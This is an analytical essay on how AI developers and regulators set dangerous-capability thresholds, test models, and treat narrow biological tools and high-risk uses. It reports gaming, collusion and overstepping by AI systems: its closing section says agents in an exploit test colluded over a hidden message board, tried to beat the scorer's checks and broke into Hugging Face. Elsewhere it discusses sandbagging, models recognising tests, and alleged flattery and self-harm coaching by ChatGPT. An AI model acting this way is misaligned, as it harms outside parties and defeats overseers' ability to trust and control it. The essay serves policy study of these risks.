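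Next, the company chooses its tests. Nobody can check the biological threshold directly by asking a novice to build a weapon, so testers measure easier things, such as how well a model answers questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet EU and Californian law, describes quick tests with pass marks fixed in advance. A low score can help rule out the dangerous capability. Because a model can score high without having it, OpenAI also considers evidence that takes longer to gather, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model. It then judges all the evidence together.

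Tests can miss dangerous capabilities, so companies add a safety margin. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "alert threshold" meant to flag a model that might reach the critical level before its next full assessment. OpenAI has sometimes treated a threshold as crossed because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

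Ruling out a capability is hard partly for statistical reasons. Suppose a model fails a dangerous task in all of 30 attempts. Its true success rate could still be 9.5 percent, because a model with that rate would fail 30 times in a row in about one in 20 such tests. An attacker who made 30 attempts with such a model would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Nobody knows how large the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer, so that a model could be scaled up considerably before it became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer and that existing techniques could not predict one with confidence, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

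A company can also rewrite its thresholds, since in the United States it chooses them itself. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were by then approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The new version may well be stricter, because the changes announced so far add monitoring and apply safeguards earlier.

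The safeguards can also depend on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace of development. Google DeepMind may likewise accept a model that has crossed a threshold partly because other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This argument is reasonable for one company acting alone but a poor basis for a law, because a legislature can bind all the competitors at once.

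### Four versions of the biological threshold

The three companies and the EU all address biological weapons but describe the danger differently. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted the EU's version, the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk.

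| | Who gets help | What the model helps them do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| OpenAI (High) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
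| Google DeepMind (September 2025 wording) | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale, in reference scenarios | Not stated |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors in general | Develop, acquire or use such weapons more easily or with greater impact | Not stated |

Suppose a model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen but not spread it. OpenAI would probably have to rate the model High, whereas Anthropic could argue that it fell short of their threshold, which also covers deploying the pathogen. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower "tracked" level for risks that are significant but less than severe, which could cover models that fall just short of its critical level.

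The baseline matters even more, because a company that compared each new model with the best public models of the day might find only a little extra danger every time, even as the total help available to a novice kept growing. OpenAI avoids this by comparing every model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic also uses a fixed baseline, the best AI of 2023, for its upper biological threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

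The EU's version defines a risk but largely leaves developers to decide what level of capability is too dangerous. They must define their own tiers, including at least one that their model has not yet reached, and add a safety margin. OpenAI describes the risk in nearly the same way as the code, then adds tiers that repeat the biological wording of its own High and Critical thresholds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

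None of the four versions contains a number, so it is unclear whether a model that raised a novice's chance of success from 5 to 8 percent would be giving "meaningful" assistance. A regulator could make such a threshold easier to enforce by stating how large an effect matters and what kind of experiment should measure it.

### Question sets

The cheapest tests to run are sets of difficult questions. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, including knowledge that people usually learn on the job. Expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 answered 44 percent correctly and outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

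Question-and-answer tests are the best design for comparing models, because every developer can run the same questions on every model. They also show whether a model has knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere. But answering a question about a failed experiment is only one part of a long project. In the test, the model doesn't have to notice that something has gone wrong, and nobody has to carry out its advice. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model would be little help, if the testers brought out its full ability. A high score is a reason to run more expensive tests.

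### Cyber exercises

Cyber tests can come much closer to real attacks, because models can carry out every step on a computer. Some are single puzzles in which the model exploits a flaw to reach a hidden piece of text, and others use whole simulated networks. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute built a corporate network for a 32-step attack, which it estimated would take a human expert about 14 hours. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months after that version of GPT-4o, completed 9.8, and the best single run of any model, with a larger budget, reached step 22. OpenAI's designation of Astra suggests that the newest models can do considerably more.

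These exercises are good evidence that a model can link many skills together. They are weaker evidence of how often attacks would succeed in practice, because real networks have defenders and their weaknesses are less predictable than those a test designer plants. The exercises also can't measure how many criminals would use the model or how quickly companies would fix the flaws it found.

Realistic tests can themselves be dangerous, because testers have to relax a model's safeguards to see what it can really do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards for this reason.

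### Trials with novices

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people, which is closer to the wording of the biological thresholds. Researchers give one group access to a model and the other only the internet, then compare the groups' results. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start.

Anthropic ran a small trial of this kind before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stricter protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

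*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports how novices did on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Those with access to language models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.6 to 6.9). Four of the sets also had results from experts using the internet, and novices with models did better than those experts on three of them.

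A trial in a real laboratory had a very different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use language models or the internet alone for tasks that together resembled a procedure for producing a virus.

| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core procedure | 5.2% | 6.6% |
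| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.6, so the true effect could range from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

The two larger trials are compatible, because a model can greatly improve a novice's answers and still be little help to someone with poor technique and a contaminated sample. A company that relied only on question sets or written plans could therefore greatly overestimate how much its model helps a novice in the laboratory. But only about nine people in the laboratory trial completed the core procedure, so the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

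No ethical uplift trial can include the people a regulator worries about. Volunteers work on harmless substitutes for a limited time, while a determined attacker might practise for a year or recruit a friend with laboratory experience. Trials are also too slow to run on every new model. Hong and colleagues published their results early in 2026, about half a year after the experiment ended, and developers have since released much stronger models. Trials would be more useful for calibrating quicker tests, by finding the score on a question set at which models begin to make a practical difference.

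### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

If a dangerous skill were separate from general ability, a developer could remove it and keep the rest. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

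By this measure, the intervention cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model (9.5 of 57.5 percentage points). The effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent. If an attack took ten independent steps and each succeeded at the rate measured in the test, the full attack would succeed 37 percent of the time without the intervention and 12 percent with it.

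The most likely explanation is that hacking depends heavily on general programming skill. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find its errors and keep trying until something works has most of what it needs to find and exploit a security flaw. But Moonshot's filter may also have missed a lot of relevant material. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to vary how strictly they filter the data and compare the effects on hacking and ordinary programming. The comparison with the predecessor is even weaker evidence, because the two models probably differ in many other ways.

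The result gives regulators some reason to use general ability as a warning sign. They shouldn't assume that a model that excels at programming is harmless because its developer has removed the hacking material. But only a specific test could have revealed the difference between 90.5 and 81 percent. Moonshot has published the model's parameters, so others could try to train the missing knowledge back in. A regulator should test how easily they could do this.

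### How tests understate what a model can do

Like a generality test, a danger threshold gives companies a reason to prefer low scores. The simplest problem is weak elicitation, where a test fails, deliberately or not, to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In the AI Security Institute's cyber exercises, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent. A test with a small budget can therefore miss an ability that an attacker with a larger one could bring out.

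People can also use a model poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices working with them. An uplift trial with inexperienced users may therefore underestimate how much a model would help someone who had learned to use it well. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better methods.

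Companies also have some freedom to choose tests that suit them, because they select the question sets, decide what score would cause concern and interpret conflicting results. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the update, welcomes the new tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

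Sandbagging, whether by the developer or the model, is harder to detect because the test may be sound. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper limit for the model's ability, but it doesn't explain how to calculate that limit. A general capability score could provide a starting point, since hazardous knowledge tends to rise with it. If a model did far worse on a biology test than its general score predicted, testers should look for a reason. The cause might be sandbagging, or the developer might have removed biological material from the training data.

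Test results are harder to trust when a model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Alignment evaluations measure how a model chooses to behave, so the figure doesn't show that the model hid any ability. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic considers strong covert capabilities unlikely in its models, but lists as limitations that they might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and might recognise tests more often.

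### Protocols, retests and embedded assessors

A regulator can limit weak elicitation by setting a minimum protocol for the tools, number of attempts and computing budget used in testing. Developers could also register their tests and pass marks in advance, as medical researchers register trials, and report every result. Anthropic objects that AI is changing too quickly for the company to specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is a fair objection to a fixed list of tests, but it applies less to a minimum protocol, because testers could meet the minimum and then add newer methods.

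The regulator should also retest some models itself, with the same precautions as for a generality test, such as keeping the questions secret. The European Commission already has the power to do this, though its small evaluation team could examine only a few models thoroughly. OpenAI has called for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release.

Embedded assessors work inside the company, where they can see more than an outsider given only a finished model. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors work within an agreed scope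 and publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor with good access could find out whether a company had dropped an unfavourable test or tried hard enough to elicit a model's abilities. But the arrangements are voluntary, and the companies choose the assessors. Anthropic's scaling policy requires full external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. Crossing a biological threshold does not trigger this requirement, though a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review at any time. A law could give assessors a right of access and let the regulator choose or approve them.

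### Why tests can't be the first filter

Capability tests come too late for a company to use them in deciding how to protect a model during training. Google DeepMind does its full assessment before a new model's first external release, and by then employees may have been using the model for months.

A company also needs some idea of what a model can do before it can choose precautions for testing it. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated the model's abilities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost. It decides whether to monitor a model based on a rough comparison of overall ability, rather than waiting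 for the model to fail a specific cyber test.

Fully testing every model version would be wasteful. Google DeepMind looks at a new version's size, its types of input and output, and its results on general benchmarks to help decide whether it needs another full assessment. A regulator could similarly require tests for models above a certain level of compute or general ability. This would also weaken companies' incentive to avoid looking for dangerous capabilities, because the duty to test would no longer depend on what they had already found.

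Tests cover only the dangers that someone has thought of and found a way to measure. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria, including that evaluators can measure it. The company can't fully study help with nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and its methods for assessing harmful manipulation are still at an early stage. Companies also differ in which capabilities they list as dangerous. OpenAI has designated a model Critical for its cyber capabilities, while none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically about cyberattacks. A model can therefore pass every test in one company's policy and still have a capability that another company considers critical.

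## Narrow systems that are dangerous

One of the best-known demonstrations of dangerous AI used MegaSyn, a program built only to design molecules for new drugs. It normally avoids toxic molecules. In 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that when they reversed that goal, the program proposed about 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, these molecules included known toxic agents and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic.

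Reversing MegaSyn's goal from finding drugs to finding poisons did not broaden the system or enlarge the company that made it, and the six-hour run used very little compute compared with training a language model. A regulator who looked only at breadth, compute or company size would therefore have seen no difference between the two uses.

The experiment is weaker evidence about attacks, because the researchers made none of the molecules, and some would probably turn out to be less toxic than predicted or very hard to produce. The 40,000 molecules also add less danger than the number suggests, since deadly agents were already known and an attacker needs only one.

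### Biological tools

Biology has many more specialist programs. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describes AI-enabled biological tools as "narrow but highly capable" systems trained on biological data. Some predict a protein's shape, and others design new proteins or predict how mutations would change a virus. Scientists use them to develop vaccines and cancer treatments, but a few of the tools could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

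In 2025 the Centre and RAND, an American research organisation, produced a Global Risk Index of AI biological tools. According to *Global Risk Index* (Zakaria, 2026), they found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They then combined ratings of each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities with ratings of its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 tools were rated "red", for high concern, and 15 "amber", for case-by-case follow-up, while the other 29 needed no immediate action.

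The researchers deliberately picked advanced tools, so we can't conclude that a quarter of all biological tools are this worrying. They also judged potential misuse rather than recording actual harm. But even a few dangerous tools would be a problem for a law that covers only general models. More than 60 percent of the red tools are open source, and developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a researcher's summary of the latest International AI Safety Report, says that only 3 percent of 375 biological tools have any safeguards.

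Some developers have tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, but its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. This could work better than Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a genome model has no general programming ability that could make up for what was removed. However, Evo 2 is open, so other people can train it further. Halstead warns in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that users can usually strip the safeguards from an open model easily and cheaply. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that an open model will continue to lack the knowledge its developers left out.

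### How the EU and American rules would treat them

A protein model would normally fail the European Commission's working test for generality, however much compute its developer used, because it produces strings of letters that stand for amino acids. These strings can't be used to hold a conversation or reason about other subjects.

The Act's own definition is less clear. Soon after the Act passed, Halstead noted that some biological tools do a wide range of biological tasks, though far fewer kinds of task than GPT-4. Such a model would be general-purpose under the definition in the International AI Safety Report of 2025, which accepts breadth within a single field. If the EU adopted that reading, the Commission could place a broad protein model in the upper tier by designation. But a tool that did only one dangerous thing would still be narrow under either definition, such as a program that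 only predicted which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity, as several of the red tools can.

The high compute thresholds would miss these tools too. *ESMC 6B*, the model card for a leading protein model, gives its training compute as 2.37 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about 40 times below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and 400 times below the American states' 10²⁶. For Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, the usual formula gives

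6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is also below both thresholds. Lowering the EU threshold to 10²³ would cover both models, but it would also bring in hundreds of ordinary chatbots.

The revenue test in the state laws is also poorly suited to the problem. The 57 advanced tools come from 24 countries, and many biological tools come from research groups, which have little or no revenue.

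### A compute threshold for biology

Executive Order 14110 tried to deal with this by requiring developers to report any model trained with more than 10²³ operations "using primarily biological sequence data", such as DNA or protein sequences. This threshold was a thousandth of the order's main one, and it was the only compute threshold any government had set for a particular field. Halstead explains that developers had to describe their plans and how they managed risk, including any efforts to find dangerous capabilities and prevent theft. They did not have to test the model or withhold it from release. The requirement lapsed with the rest of the order.

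A lower threshold for one field makes sense because specialist models need less compute, but few models reached this one. Halstead counted three above 10²³ FLOP and thought the duty might apply to only one of them. One of the three, Galactica, was a language model trained largely on scientific papers, so the duty's scope depended heavily on how "primarily" was interpreted.

Suppose one developer trains a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, using 40 percent on biological sequences and the rest on text. Another uses 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, all on biological sequences. The first model has had 2 × 10²³ FLOP of biological training, well above the second model's total, but only the second would have been covered. A developer could even take a model out of the category by adding ordinary text to its training data. A regulator could fix this by counting the compute used on biological data, whatever its share of the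 total. The regulator would then need reliable records of the training data, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns that these may be technically difficult to verify.

A more basic problem is that a biological tool may need very little compute. *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning*, the developer's page about PoET-2, reports that the model beats far larger ones with 182 million parameters. By the usual formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 92 trillion tokens to reach 10²³ FLOP. The performance claim comes from the company that sells the model, but if small models are even roughly this good, no practical compute threshold will separate the dangerous tools from the harmless ones. Halstead also expects compute to be a less reliable guide in biology because the tools differ so much from one another.

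The order's lower threshold would not have applied to MegaSyn, because the model works with small molecules rather than biological sequences.

### Testing the tool or controlling its use

Testing for dangerous capabilities would be the most direct way to identify a red tool, but it is harder than testing a chatbot. Testers usually ask whether a chatbot will give a novice information that experts already have. They may have to ask whether a design tool can produce something new and dangerous. Halstead points out that the answer could itself be hazardous, and that checking whether a design works could mean making it.

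Halstead therefore suggests that governments first draw up a list of dangerous capabilities and review the published literature for tools that seem to have them. The reviews should stay confidential so that attackers can't use them as a guide. The Global Risk Index shows that experts can sort tools this way, and RAND is developing a continuously updated version. A regulator could base duties on a tool's rating, which would cover dangerous tools regardless of their breadth or compute.

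A rating based on published papers usually comes after release, which is too late for an open tool, and a developer who wanted a low rating could leave worrying results out of the paper. RAND also plans a calculator for developers to assess their own tools, which could help before release, but RAND stresses that it won't be a safety certificate. Research funders could require an independent assessment before developers publish a model, at least for tools in the most worrying categories.

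The EU AI Act's rules on high-risk uses would probably not help. They apply to the purposes a developer intends, and no legitimate developer intends a tool to be used for making biological weapons. The Act's list of high-risk areas also doesn't include such weapons. Halstead concludes that the Commission could not add them by itself, so legislators would have to amend the Act.

Restricting who can use a tool is more promising. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes "managed access", in which the developer decides who may use a tool based on the tool's risk and evidence that the user is legitimate. A university virologist might get a tool that an anonymous customer could not. This can't do much about tools that are already open, because the developer no longer controls access to them. It would also go against strong norms of openness in biology, and could slow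 useful research if the checks took months.

Governments can also intervene outside the model. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures that RAND recommends, including protection for biological datasets as well as tools. Restricting data could make it harder to add back what developers like Evo 2's have left out, unless that data is already public. Halstead would require DNA synthesis companies to screen every order. Screening applies whether the customer used a narrow tool, a general model or no AI, but it would have to improve along with the design tools.

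### Do specialist tools need general models?

Defenders of generality as a trigger can reply that most criminals could do little with a protein model. They would need biological knowledge and often programming skill to use it, and a laboratory to make anything physical from its output. Halstead agreed that novices were unlikely to use such tools successfully. A general model could remove some of these barriers by interpreting a request in plain language, choosing the right tool, running it and explaining the result. On this view, regulators should concentrate on general models because they make the specialist tools accessible.

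Evidence for part of this argument is growing. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, considers how general agents could coordinate several biological tools and make them accessible to more people. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the independent biosecurity group SecureBio, found that the general model Sol excelled at running protein-design workflows and even at reproducing published biological AI tools. If a developer withholds a tool but publishes its method, others may therefore soon be able to rebuild it with a general model.

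The trial of novices by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggests that laboratory work is still an obstacle. Zakaria argues that connecting biological tools to general models could lower the barriers to misuse, but neither the Sol tests nor the trial measured how much the combination would help a novice carry out a project from start to finish.

The reply also doesn't address people who are already experts. Halstead estimates that thousands of people can make viruses from scratch without AI. A tool that solves a problem no human has solved could matter much more to them than a chatbot that explains basic techniques. As in the earlier five-step example, the narrow model adds the most danger when someone else can do the other steps. Regulating general models may be a good way to keep specialist tools from novices, but it doesn't keep them from experts.

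### When the general model is also the specialist

The distinction between narrow and general models is becoming harder to maintain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) announced that the company's general models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five intended targets. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, says the models' experimental success rate was still lower than that of specialised models.

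| Task | Tested | Bound to the target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 | 10.9% |
| Redesigned binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

Designing the small proteins was the hardest of the three tasks, because in the other two the model started from antibodies that already worked. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, then specialist models supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Even with this help, the success rate was below the 19 percent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialist protein-design model. Differences in the targets and methods could explain some of that gap.

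On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a specified feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion, a well-known specialized model. But 43.7 percent of the designs from a newer, unreleased OpenAI model met the requirements, compared with 27.8 percent of RFdiffusion's. Nobody has confirmed the newer model's designs in a laboratory. If the result holds up, a general model has outperformed RFdiffusion at one of the tasks it specializes in, which weakens the argument that the best system at a dangerous task will always be narrow.

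Designing a protein that binds to a target is ordinary drug research, so these results don't show that GPT-6.2 is dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model was highly capable in biology, but that its changes from earlier models were mixed and didn't amount to a distinct jump.

Developers are also combining the abilities of general language models with those of specialist biology tools. OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind, can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers tests for biological risk and access based on trust in the user, much as NTI recommends for specialist tools. *AMix-2* (2026) presents a model that handles written language and protein sequences, so it can reason about biology and design proteins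 without a separate program for each task.

These hybrids fit the EU's rules better than older biological tools do. Halstead predicted that models combining language and biological design would count as general-purpose, and those that generate text and were trained with enough compute normally would. A general model also remains general when its maker trains it further in biology. As dangerous biological skills move into general models, the generality trigger will cover more of them. It will not cover the specialist tools that people have already downloaded, and general agents can now run tools of that kind.

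## What recorded harms show about context and reach

Most of the evidence so far concerns what AI systems could do. Recorded harms often involve ordinary technology that did damage mainly because of how somebody used it. Such cases support basing duties on deployment context. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the model mainly responsible had no customers, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

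### Bans and high-risk uses

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminate scraping of images to build face-recognition databases.

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible, among other things. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an independent safety check. It also counts if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as marking exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Neither condition depends on the system's breadth, its compute or the size of the company.

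The July 2026 amendment postponed both sets of duties. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so a welfare agency could keep using an old one unchanged for more than three years.

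A listed use doesn't always make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 6* page, which reproduces the legal text, sets out an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
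- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exemption. This rules out a program that scores job applicants on their predicted performance, but one that files applications by date could qualify.

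South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, similarly places duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as healthcare, energy, hiring and lending. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The law also sets separate safety duties for systems above a compute threshold, so South Korea, like the EU, does not regulate by context alone.

### Harm from narrow systems

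From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check for errors and fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that pushed many of them into severe debt. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

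The model was only part of the cause. Officials demanded full repayment over small mistakes, which would have ruined families no matter how the authority had selected them. But the case shows that very little AI can do serious harm when a powerful institution acts on its output. The model did one task and used far less compute than any threshold in this field.

A rule based on use would have been much more likely to cover this system. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help decide who gets essential public services, and a model that scores parents on their personal characteristics would probably count as profiling, which rules out the exemption. But the European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system counts as AI under the Act, so a checklist written by officials might have singled out the same families without being covered.

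"Nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude, are another example. An app that does only this is about as narrow as a product can be, even if its maker built it on a general image model. The EU's ban on such systems took effect on 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text of the ban, which covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, made without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

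Both bans apply to selling, supplying or using such a system. The fine can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. That is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep these apps off their services. This is sensible because a small app maker can be hard to trace or fine but still needs an app store or search engine to reach most of its customers.

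Under the ban, providers must also have adequate technical safeguards against creating this material, such as abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). A general image generator without them could therefore break the law, even if it wasn't built for abuse. The regulator doesn't have to decide whether a product is narrow or general, because the rule depends on what the system produces. This approach works because the harm is specific and easy to describe in advance.

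### Allegations against a general chatbot

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI over ChatGPT (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, helped people plan violent attacks, and coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves.

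OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards and parental controls. The states' claims are still allegations, and a court would have to decide whether the chatbot behaved as they describe and whether it caused the injuries.

If the allegations are true, breadth was part of the problem. People used one product as a friend, a doctor and an adviser on violence, and a provider can't easily list every role in advance. Ordinary conversation isn't on the EU's high-risk list. The EU's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people might cover some of the worst behaviour, but they wouldn't obviously cover bad medical advice that involves neither.

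Reach was probably at least as important. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them each month. It would harm 500 people a month, but a tester who tried a few thousand conversations would probably see nothing wrong. A chatbot with the same flaw and 50,000 users would harm someone about once every 20 months.

The suits rely on consumer protection law, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The states have to show only that OpenAI broke rules that apply to ordinary businesses, not that ChatGPT is general, used a certain amount of compute or belongs to a listed category. This makes it hard for a company to avoid the law by disputing how its product is classified. But the law usually works after people have been hurt, and a fine or settlement is a poor remedy for a harm that a company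 could have tested for.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. The test's designers had mistakenly included some tasks that were impossible to complete as set. Agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents in a shared software service.

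About 1,200 agents used the service as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided the work, and one agent assigned hundreds of tasks to others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the codes that prove a task complete. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they were trying to get past that check. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had never implemented it.

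The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. It found no effect on its own customers' data. The incident harmed people far less than the Dutch scandal did, but it is unusually direct evidence about loss of control because hundreds of agents carried out a real attack that nobody had asked for.

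METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. Their data also missed a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. These problems make the exact counts uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain away the message board or the attack.

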